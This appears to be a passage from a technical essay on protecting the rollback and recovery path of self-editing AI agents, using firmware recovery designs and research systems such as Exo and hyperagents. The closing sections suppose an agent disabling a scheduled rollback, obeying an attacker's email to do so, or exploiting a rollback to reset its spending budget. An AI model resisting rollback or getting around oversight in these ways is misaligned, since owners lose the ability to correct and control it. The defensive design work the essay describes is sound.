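Retirements are easier to prepare for when the provider announces them in advance. ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* page tracks such notices along with price changes, and a supervisor could check a list like this every day against the models its saved versions use. Before a model disappears, the supervisor should:

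1. Run the baseline with the replacement model on the owner's stored tasks.
2. Adjust the prompts and tools where the results have got worse.
3. Give the new pair a trial start and pin it as the baseline.
4. Mark the saved versions that still need the old model as unusable.

The supervisor can leave the other old versions unconverted, but it should keep their text in case the agent needs an earlier prompt or tool.

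An owner can also keep an open model on a local disk, where no provider can retire it. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes 140 GB and needs expensive hardware, but one with 8 billion takes 16 GB. The smaller model might do the agent's ordinary work badly, but it could still answer simple messages and explain the outage to the owner. The supervisor should test the smaller model with prompts written for it and a short list of tools, because the main agent's harness may not suit it.

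## The part of the system the agent must not be able to edit

If an agent can edit every file on its machine, it can also edit its supervisor, the record of saved versions and the backups. A mistake in any of these may go unnoticed until somebody needs a rollback and it fails. Some part of the system therefore has to be protected from the agent's edits. Device makers have long had to decide how large such a part should be, what it should be able to do alone, and how to update it.

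### Start-up code that stays as the factory made it

Chromebooks, which run Google's ChromeOS, keep their first start-up code in a region of flash memory that a pin on the chip makes read-only. According to *Firmware Boot and Recovery*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind ChromeOS, this region holds a small boot stub and a recovery program. The rest of the firmware exists in two writable copies. When the laptop powers up, the boot stub checks the signature of one copy and starts it if the signature is valid. Otherwise it tries the other copy, and if that fails too, it starts the recovery program. According to coreboot, an open-source firmware project that supports this layout, the protected region keeps its factory contents unless someone alters the hardware.

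The recovery program loads a complete replacement system from a USB drive or SD card. The designers left out networking because it would have required more drivers, a way to enter a Wi-Fi password, and a web browser for the login pages of public hotspots. All of that code would have had to be correct when the laptop shipped, since nobody can update it afterward, and an owner would discover a fault only when trying to recover the laptop. The replacement system does most of the repair work, and Google can improve it at any time because the owner downloads it on another computer.

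A correctly signed system built for the wrong processor would pass the signature checks but not run. The design therefore includes a button the owner can press while switching the laptop on to force a recovery.

The table compares Chromebooks with devices covered by U-Boot's *boot flow*, the Android Open Source Project, and Raspberry Pi (2026), which makes small, cheap computers.

| Device | What takes over | What it can work without | What it still needs |
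|---|---|---|---|
| Chromebook | Recovery program in write-protected memory | Both writable firmware copies, the installed system and a network | A USB drive or SD card prepared on another computer |
| Raspberry Pi 4 and 5 | First start-up stage in read-only memory | A working second-stage bootloader | An SD card with a new bootloader |
| Boards with Amlogic chips | Start-up code inside the chip | Any attached storage | Another computer, connected by USB |
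| Older Android phones | A second, complete Linux system in its own partition | The main system | A working bootloader |

Only the Android recovery system is in ordinary writable storage, so it is the easiest of the four to improve and to damage.

An agent's supervisor should be able to restore a version of the agent from the local disk without using a language model, a package server or the agent's own libraries. If the supervisor shares a Python installation with the agent, a library upgrade by the agent could break the supervisor too.

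### How Exo divides an agent

Exo, the system by Krentsel and colleagues from November 2026, draws a similar line through a self-editing agent. The agent can edit its executor, the program that builds the model's input, runs the tools, retrieves memories, and decides when and how to make further edits. Beneath the executor are the parts the agent must not edit:

- the history, which records every message, tool call, result and change of executor;
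- a store that keeps the earlier versions of memories and other files;
- the credentials, and the controls of the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent works;
- the guardian, an independent program that alone can activate a new executor.

The executor's source code appears as files in the sandbox, so the agent edits it with the same tools it uses for other work. When the agent requests a replacement, the guardian builds the new version and activates it if it passes a check. The agent then continues the same task, with its history and files intact. During one combat task in the online game RuneScape, the agent edited itself 16 times.

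Krentsel and colleagues describe the system's state at step *t* as

*s*ₜ = (*d*ₜ, *e*ₜ, πₜ),

where *d*ₜ is the stored data, including the history, *e*ₜ is the sandbox, and πₜ is the active executor. The agent chooses an operation *a*ₜ, and a protected mechanism *K* carries it out:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *K*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ).

*K* has to obey two rules, which they call contracts. Under the storage contract, the history can only grow. If *H*(*d*) is the history in the stored data, then

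*H*(*d*ₜ) ≼ *H*(*d*ₜ₊₁),

where ≼ means that the left side is the beginning of the right side. A history of "message, tool call" may become "message, tool call, result", but it may never become "message, result".

The replacement contract covers a request to install a candidate π′:

πₜ₊₁ = π′ if *G*(*s*ₜ, π′) = 1, and πₜ₊₁ = πₜ otherwise.

*G* is the guardian's decision, 1 for accept and 0 for reject. If the guardian rejects the candidate, the current executor stays active.

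The proof that the agent can't erase its history uses induction. It assumes that the starting state is sound, that every change to protected data goes through *K*, and that each operation *K* permits keeps the existing records. The storage contract holds at the start, and every step preserves it because *K* permits nothing that would break it, so it holds after any number of steps and replacements. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its edits, so it covers careless and hostile agents as well as careful ones.

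The same reasoning applies to executors. If the original executor had a certain property and the guardian accepts only candidates that have it, then every executor had that property when the guardian installed it.

### What the proof leaves open

Exo's default guardian checks only that the candidate builds, so the proof guarantees nothing more. A program that builds but crashes one second after starting would pass, and so would feralghost's unsupported model name. Krentsel and colleagues suggest stronger guardians that would try the candidate in a copy of the environment, have a model review it, or ask a person for approval, but they leave these for later work.

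A hung executor satisfies both contracts, because its history doesn't shrink and nothing has replaced it without permission. The agent can't request a replacement, because it would have to use a tool in the hung executor. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that recovery from a hang needs a separate authority that can stop the executor and start a fallback. MOSS's host daemon has that authority.

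Exo also sends rollbacks through the guardian. If the guardian has to rebuild the old code, a library that is no longer on its download server could block the rollback. A supervisor should therefore keep old versions built and ready to start.

The assumption that every change goes through *K* can also fail. Exo's development configuration leaves much of the system writable and doesn't enforce the boundary, so the proof doesn't apply to an agent running in it. An operator can test the boundary by having the agent try to delete a history record and replace its executor directly, both of which should fail.

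Exo's experiments measured cost and task success. On 100 reserved AppWorld tasks, the self-editing agent passed 96.9%, as did an identical agent that couldn't edit itself, but the self-editing agent's model cost was 61% lower. It finished the RuneScape combat task for $3.71, compared with $7.26 for OpenAI's Codex. On game quests, which offered little repetition, it cost $0.28 per quest point, more than Codex's $0.24. These results show that self-editing can pay for itself when tasks are similar.

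Krentsel and colleagues don't show how well Exo recovers from a bad edit. They report no experiment in which they installed a faulty executor, and they don't say how many candidates the guardian rejected. Exo has handled roughly 10,000 tasks in production, so such numbers may well exist.

### Small core or large core?

Exo's core runtime, which includes the protected mechanisms, has about 20,000 lines of code. The executor that the agent starts with has about 1,000.

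One reason to keep the core small is that the agent can't repair faults inside it. If code contains an average of one undiscovered fault per thousand lines, a core of 20,000 lines would have about 20, while a supervisor of 500 lines would have a 61% chance of having none (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Most of those 20 faults wouldn't block a recovery, but nobody can tell in advance which ones would. Krentsel and colleagues favor a small core for a different reason. They expect models to improve, and a better model can improve only the parts of the harness it may edit.

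A larger core can also protect an agent's skills, the stored instructions for particular jobs. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that an agent need a person's approval to change a skill it has loaded, and that the system log every attempt along with hashes of the old and new contents. An approved change creates a new skill, which needs verification before the next session. Without this rule, the agent could get a harmless skill verified and then rewrite it. The harness by Tayebati and colleagues protects its evaluator and test cases for similar reasons.

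Protecting more of the system also has drawbacks. If skill changes needed the owner's approval, an agent that changed its skills as often as Hope changes its code would ask about 47 times a week, and the owner would probably soon stop reading the requests. A larger core also needs more updates. A core that handles logins has to change whenever a provider changes its login method, while one that only starts and stops programs can stay the same for years.

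#### Letting the agent edit how it improves itself

The procedure that writes an agent's edits can be left outside the core, where the agent can change it. The Darwin Gödel Machine has a fixed step that reads an agent's test results and decides what to improve. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes that step editable. A hyperagent is a single program that does the tasks and modifies agents, so it can rewrite its own method of improvement.

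They tested it on four kinds of work: coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading Olympiad mathematics. In one experiment, the agents did two of these jobs: they predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper and wrote the reward function that trains a simulated robot. Each version had five runs of 100 rounds, and the table gives the median test scores.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot training |
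|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| Editable improvement procedure | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Fixed improvement procedure | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Editable, but each new version replaces the last | 0.00 | 0.116 |

The zeros exaggerate the gap. The starting agent scored zero on the papers because its answers had the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. Results also varied widely between runs. Still, the full version did significantly better than both restricted versions on both jobs, and the last row is further evidence for keeping old versions.

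The hyperagents couldn't change the evaluator, the test data, the language model or the number of rounds. In the main experiments, they also couldn't change the rule for choosing which earlier version to build on. The researchers fixed these parts partly for safety and to prevent agents from gaming the evaluation. One hyperagent wrote its own performance tracker, which compared the average score of the last five versions with that of the previous five. The tracker helps the agent, but a supervisor shouldn't use it to decide whether to roll back, because the agent can edit it.

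If an agent ruins its improvement procedure, the supervisor can restore the old one. This suggests that the agent should be barred from editing only those parts where a change could prevent its owner from getting a working version back. These are the saved versions, the record of which ones passed, the tests behind that record, the backups, the program that starts and stops the agent, and the owner's channel to that program. The agent can be allowed to edit its prompts, tools and improvement procedure, provided that the supervisor has saved them.

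These parts don't all have to be equally hard to change. Chromebooks combine a small, permanent recovery program with a large, replaceable recovery system. An agent's supervisor could similarly have two layers, neither of which the agent could edit. The inner layer would be a few hundred lines of code that stop the agent, start a saved version and accept commands from the owner. The outer layer would hold the tests, history and credentials, and the owner could update it and the inner layer could restore it. This design would have most of the benefits of both a small core and a large one.

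### Updating the recovery path

On older Android phones, the main system and the recovery system update each other in turn. The recovery system installs the new main system while the main system isn't running. At the next normal start, the new main system checks the recovery partition against its intended contents and rewrites it if they differ. If the power fails during either step, the phone still has one complete system.

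The new main system rewrites the recovery partition the first time it starts, before anyone knows whether the new system works well. An agent's owner should update the supervisor only after the supervisor has confirmed the agent's current version. If both were new and something failed, it would be hard to tell which one was at fault.

Newer phones avoid some of this risk. The Android Open Source Project's *recovery images* tells makers of phones with two slots to put recovery in the boot partition rather than a separate one. Each slot then has its own recovery system, and updating one doesn't change the other.

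A recovery path can also add a new cause of failure. On phones without two slots, the start-up check could cover both the main system and the recovery partition, so a damaged recovery partition could stop an otherwise healthy phone from starting. In *AVB*, cfig changed Android's build process to separate the two checks. Likewise, an agent should be able to start and do ordinary work, but not edit itself, while its supervisor is down.

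When a macOS update replaces the recovery system on an Apple silicon Mac, the installer may copy the old one to a fallback volume, according to The Eclectic Light Company's *Use Fallback Recovery on Apple silicon Macs* (2026). The copy's features are a little out of date, but it doesn't depend on the new version. A brand-new Mac may not have this copy until its first update.

An old copy of the supervisor can stop working if the system around it changes. Raspberry Pi warns owners not to install a bootloader older than the one the board came with, because the board may not start. An agent's owner should therefore retest the old supervisor after every major operating system update.

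A recovery path that nobody tests can break unnoticed, as one did in Windows. According to Microsoft's *October 14, 2025—KB5066835 (OS Builds 26200.6899 and 26100.6899)* (2025), the October 14 security update stopped USB keyboards and mice from working in the Windows recovery environment. They still worked in Windows itself, so people wouldn't have noticed the fault in ordinary use. If their computer then failed to start, they would have seen the recovery menu but been unable to choose anything from it. Microsoft released a fix on October 20, according to Pureinfotech's *KB5070773 fixes USB bug on WinRE for Windows 11 25H2, 24H2* (2025).

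Trying to select an option in the recovery menu, rather than just opening the menu, would have revealed this fault, so a rehearsal of an agent's fallback needs to include a test message.

An owner could update a supervisor in this order:

1. Confirm the agent's current version and block self-edits.
2. Install the new supervisor beside the old one and give it a disposable copy of the agent.
3. Break the copy in several ways, for example by making it exit, hang or call an unsupported model, and check that the new supervisor restores it each time.
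4. Switch to the new supervisor and keep the old one installed.
5. Wait a week or two before changing anything the old supervisor relies on, such as the format of the version record.

Step 5 avoids the trouble that OpenClaw's old updaters had with converted data.

Something also has to restart the supervisor if it crashes. A second supervisor would have the same problem, so on a server it makes sense to rely on the operating system's service manager, which starts background programs and restarts them when they fail. Many other programs depend on it, so people tend to notice its faults quickly. If the whole machine hangs, the owner needs a way to restart it from outside, such as a hosting company's control panel.

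### Accidents and deliberate damage

Chromium's design lists interrupted updates and corrupted memory separately from attacks. Keeping two writable copies of the firmware is a good defense against an interrupted update, which normally damages only one of them, but a poor one against an attacker, who can rewrite both. Similarly, the write-protect switch on an SD card prevents an owner's mistake, but a compromised driver can ignore it because the computer's software decides whether to respect the switch.

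An agent can damage its own recovery path. For example, an agent that is short of disk space might delete its saved versions because they look unused. A permission error would be enough to stop it, and it would look for space elsewhere.

An agent may also have a reason to prevent a rollback. If its owner has told it to finish a long job by morning, it may try to disable a scheduled rollback that would interrupt the work. An attacker's email could also instruct it to disable the rollback. Such an agent might respond to a permission error by trying other methods, so a barrier that stops nearly every accident may do little against a deliberate attempt.

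Tayebati and colleagues design their harness only for accidents, so their results don't show how well it would hold up against an agent that tried to get around it. To address deliberate resistance, Razzhigaev and colleagues give Hope standing instructions that the operator's emergency stop must halt every process at once and that no code, prompt or argument from the agent may delay it. Hope has shown no resistance so far, but a model can disregard instructions, so the launcher outside Hope's repository is more dependable protection.

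An agent could benefit from a rollback. Suppose it is allowed to spend $500 and has spent $400. If the supervisor restores a version from before the spending, along with that version's budget record, the agent can spend another $500. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose rules under which a rollback never restores permissions the agent has already used up, copies of an agent share one allowance, and a new version can't certify itself. Their proofs need the same condition as Exo's, that every protected action goes through the system's checks.

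How well the recovery path resists an agent depends largely on what separates the two:

| Barrier | What it protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only files under the agent's own account | Slips, such as writing to the wrong path | The agent can make the files writable again |
| A separate account for the supervisor | An agent without administrator rights that tries to change the supervisor or stop it | The agent can fill the disk or use up the memory, and a flaw in the operating system may give it more rights |
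| A separate machine | Disk failures, and an agent that has taken over its own machine | A login that works on both machines gives the agent a way in |
| Write protection in hardware | All software on the device | A person with physical access can remove it |

A sensible minimum for any self-editing agent is to run it under a different account from the one that owns its supervisor and backups, which takes little effort to set up. This works only if the agent has no administrator rights. Such rights also made the damage from Claude Code's faulty updater possible. If an agent handles money or reads strangers' emails, its supervisor and backups should be on another machine, where its login lets it add new backups but not change or delete old ones.

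Protection can fail unnoticed, so the supervisor also needs a way to detect changes to itself. The US standards agency NIST covers protection, detection and recovery in its 2018 firmware guidelines. For an agent, the daily hash check of the recovery files should run on the second machine, because a damaged supervisor may not report its own damage.
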